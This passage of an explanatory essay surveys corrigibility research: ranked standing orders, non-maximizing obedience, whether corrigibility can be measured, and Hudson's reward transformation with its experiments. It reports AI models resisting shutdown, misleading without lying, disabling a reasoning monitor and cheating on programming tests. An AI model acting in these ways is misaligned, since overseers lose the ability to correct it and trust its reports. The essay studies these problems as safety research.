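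Herd considers having the model prioritize its next instruction, but this would give it a reason to resist shutdown, since a model that has shut down can't follow future instructions. He suggests a ranked list of standing orders instead. Shutting down when told to is the top priority, followed by staying open to new instructions, and then carrying out the latest one. He says this feels like "a clumsy hack", but notes that current models are fairly good at ranking several goals.

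In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a kind of obedience that would avoid the problem. The model would choose each action based on whether that action follows its instructions, without trying to maximize how many instructions it follows over time. It would shut down when told to, even though it could follow no instructions afterwards. Carlsmith compares this to a person who refuses to lie now even if refusing will lead them to tell five lies later. Most tests of instruction following can't show whether a model is obedient in this way, because they give it no chance to influence its later instructions.

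Even this kind of obedience doesn't determine whom the model should obey. Herd notes that people keep finding ways to bypass language models' safeguards, and that training a model to be more obedient could make it more likely to obey unauthorized users. Even without such tricks, models don't reliably favor the developer when the system prompt conflicts with the user's request. An authorized user could also tell a model to ignore all later requests to stop. Developers might not be able to fix this with another instruction, because a model that prioritizes earlier instructions could ignore a later one telling it not to.

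A model also shouldn't accept every claim that its training was wrong. Suppose one model has learned to refuse to help with biological weapons, and another has learned to cheat on programming tests. The first should still refuse if a user tells it that its training was a mistake, but the second should stop cheating if a developer tells it the same thing. The messages could be identical, so the models need to judge who has the authority to correct them and about what.

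Herd accepts that these problems are unsolved. He mainly replies that instruction following only has to work well enough for people to use AI to find something better. But he has become less optimistic about how much room for error this leaves. In a comment on Gillen's post, he agreed that "there really isn't much of a basin".

### What a patchwork might leave out

Training on many separate skills would probably cover common corrections, such as "stop editing that file", but the most important corrections would be much rarer. Developers can't safely create real situations in which a very capable model could prevent its own shutdown, and the model may recognize invented ones as tests. Carlsmith describes the challenge as getting good behavior to carry over from "safe" inputs, where the model has no real chance of successfully going against its developers, to "dangerous" ones, where it does.

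If instruction following is a patchwork of learned tasks, a model might handle a new situation with whichever learned skill seems closest. If it has often practiced finishing jobs despite obstacles, it could treat an attempted shutdown as another obstacle. It might also miss a correction in unusual wording that it would accept in familiar wording, or accept only corrections that agree with its other values.

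Carlsmith thinks a model could be safe even if its good behavior came from a tangle of strange drives. Image classifiers don't recognize cats exactly as people do, and specially designed pictures can fool them, but they often work well on new photographs. A model might likewise have a concept slightly different from honesty, which he calls "schmonesty", and still act honestly whenever it matters. He expects small errors in a concept to do less harm when a model uses the concept to rule out actions than when it tries to maximize the concept. For example, classifying a new picture of a cat requires a less exact concept than creating the most cat-like picture possible.

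A gap in the patchwork also doesn't have to lead to resistance. A model that hasn't learned how to respond to a shutdown request might behave oddly without trying to stay on. Carlsmith also argues in the related essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* that many of the worst actions, such as sabotage, would clearly violate most reasonable instructions. Writing suitable instructions may therefore be fairly easy, even if it is hard to make a model follow them in dangerous situations.

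The comparison with cats has limits, because a classifier doesn't search for ways around its own rules. Carlsmith recognizes that a model pursuing a long-term goal might. For example, a model that won't lie might find a way to mislead people without technically lying. If instruction following is a patchwork, there could be many gaps for such a model to find. Carlsmith hopes developers can limit the model's opportunities and keep training it on the tasks it does, so that its skills don't have to generalize as far. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on such a model once it is smarter than people.

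### Is corrigibility one thing, and can we measure it?

So far, "corrigibility" has mostly meant accepting shutdown and retraining, but many people also include following instructions, admitting mistakes and not cheating on tests. Training one of these properties might strengthen the others if they have a common core. Christiano gave about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that matters for analyzing AI systems.

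If there is no common core, evidence about one property is weak evidence about the others. A model that writes insecure code after a request for secure code is disobedient, but it might still accept retraining. Developers would need to test each property separately instead of relying on a combined score, like the one in OpenAI's study of beneficial traits.

A more basic objection is that tests on language models' outputs may not measure corrigibility at all. If someone asks a model whether it would mind being turned off, the reply shows only how it answers such questions. Corrigibility depends on what the system does when someone tries to turn it off, and a deceptive system could give the same reassuring reply as a corrigible one.

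A model's answers could still be useful evidence if they reliably predicted its actions. Researchers can check whether they do, but the results so far are discouraging, both for Llama 3.3's predictions about itself and for the model trained as a shipping dispatcher. Researchers can learn more by giving a model a real opportunity to interfere with oversight and seeing whether it does, though a model that suspects a test might still behave differently elsewhere.

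### Building acceptance into the goal

The economist Rubi Hudson proposes a method that doesn't depend on obedience carrying over to new situations. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, shows how to turn nearly any goal into one that gives an agent no reason to resist updates, which include shutdown and changes to its goal. The method has three steps:

1. **Let the agent refuse updates for free.** It then has no reason to spend effort on disabling the shutdown button.
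2. **Reward each action as if the agent had refused.** The reward is the agent's own prediction of how well the action would serve the original goal if it refused any update. The agent receives this reward immediately and cares about nothing later.
3. **Add a small bonus for accepting.** This makes accepting an update better than refusing it.

For an action $a$ in state $s$, the new reward is

$$R_C = Q_G(s, a_{\text{refuse}}) + \delta\,\mathbb{I}(\text{accept}),$$

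where $Q_G$ is the predicted total reward under the original goal, $\delta$ is the bonus, and $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses them.

In Hudson's main example, an agent has to reach a target and will probably receive a shutdown request on the way. It can prevent the request by making a detour to press a button. The table uses invented numbers and a bonus of 0.5:

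| Action | Value under the original goal | Value under the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go directly, accept shutdown | 1 | 10.5 |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.5 |

Under either goal, the agent does best to go directly, refusing to shut down under the original goal and accepting under the new one. It also gains nothing by causing a shutdown request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, whether or not anyone makes it.

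Hudson proves that this works for any goal that places no intrinsic value on its own preservation. The new goal is corrigible in the sense that the best actions are the same whether or not the goal is guaranteed to survive updates. Until someone requests an update, the agent also achieves the original goal as well as it did before, provided that its goal affects the world only through its actions. An extension covers other agents that the agent might create, but it assumes that developers can identify the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

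In a small simulated world, agents had a 90% chance of getting a shutdown request on the way to their target. Agents trained with the new goal accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one version of the test and 92% in another. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs.

Hudson also tested three language models on programming problems that they could pass only by cheating. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When their goal was simply to pass, they disabled the monitor 73% of the time when they could. With the transformed goal in the prompt, they disabled it only 1% of the time but still cheated in about 92% of cases.

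The language models received the new goal as an instruction, so this result depended on their ability to follow an unusual instruction. Training the goal into a model would remove this dependence, but the model might learn something different from the goal its developers intended. Hudson expects the training to help even then, because it always rewards accepting an update more than refusing it. Whether the model would apply that lesson to a real shutdown also depends on how it generalizes.

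The method also doesn't discourage an agent from blocking updates in ways that have no downside for it, and a shutdown can come too late to prevent harm. It doesn't protect against the wrong people controlling the updates either, who could replace a good goal with one that serves only themselves. Hudson therefore recommends deciding carefully who may send updates and which changes they may make, possibly with regulation or an oversight body.
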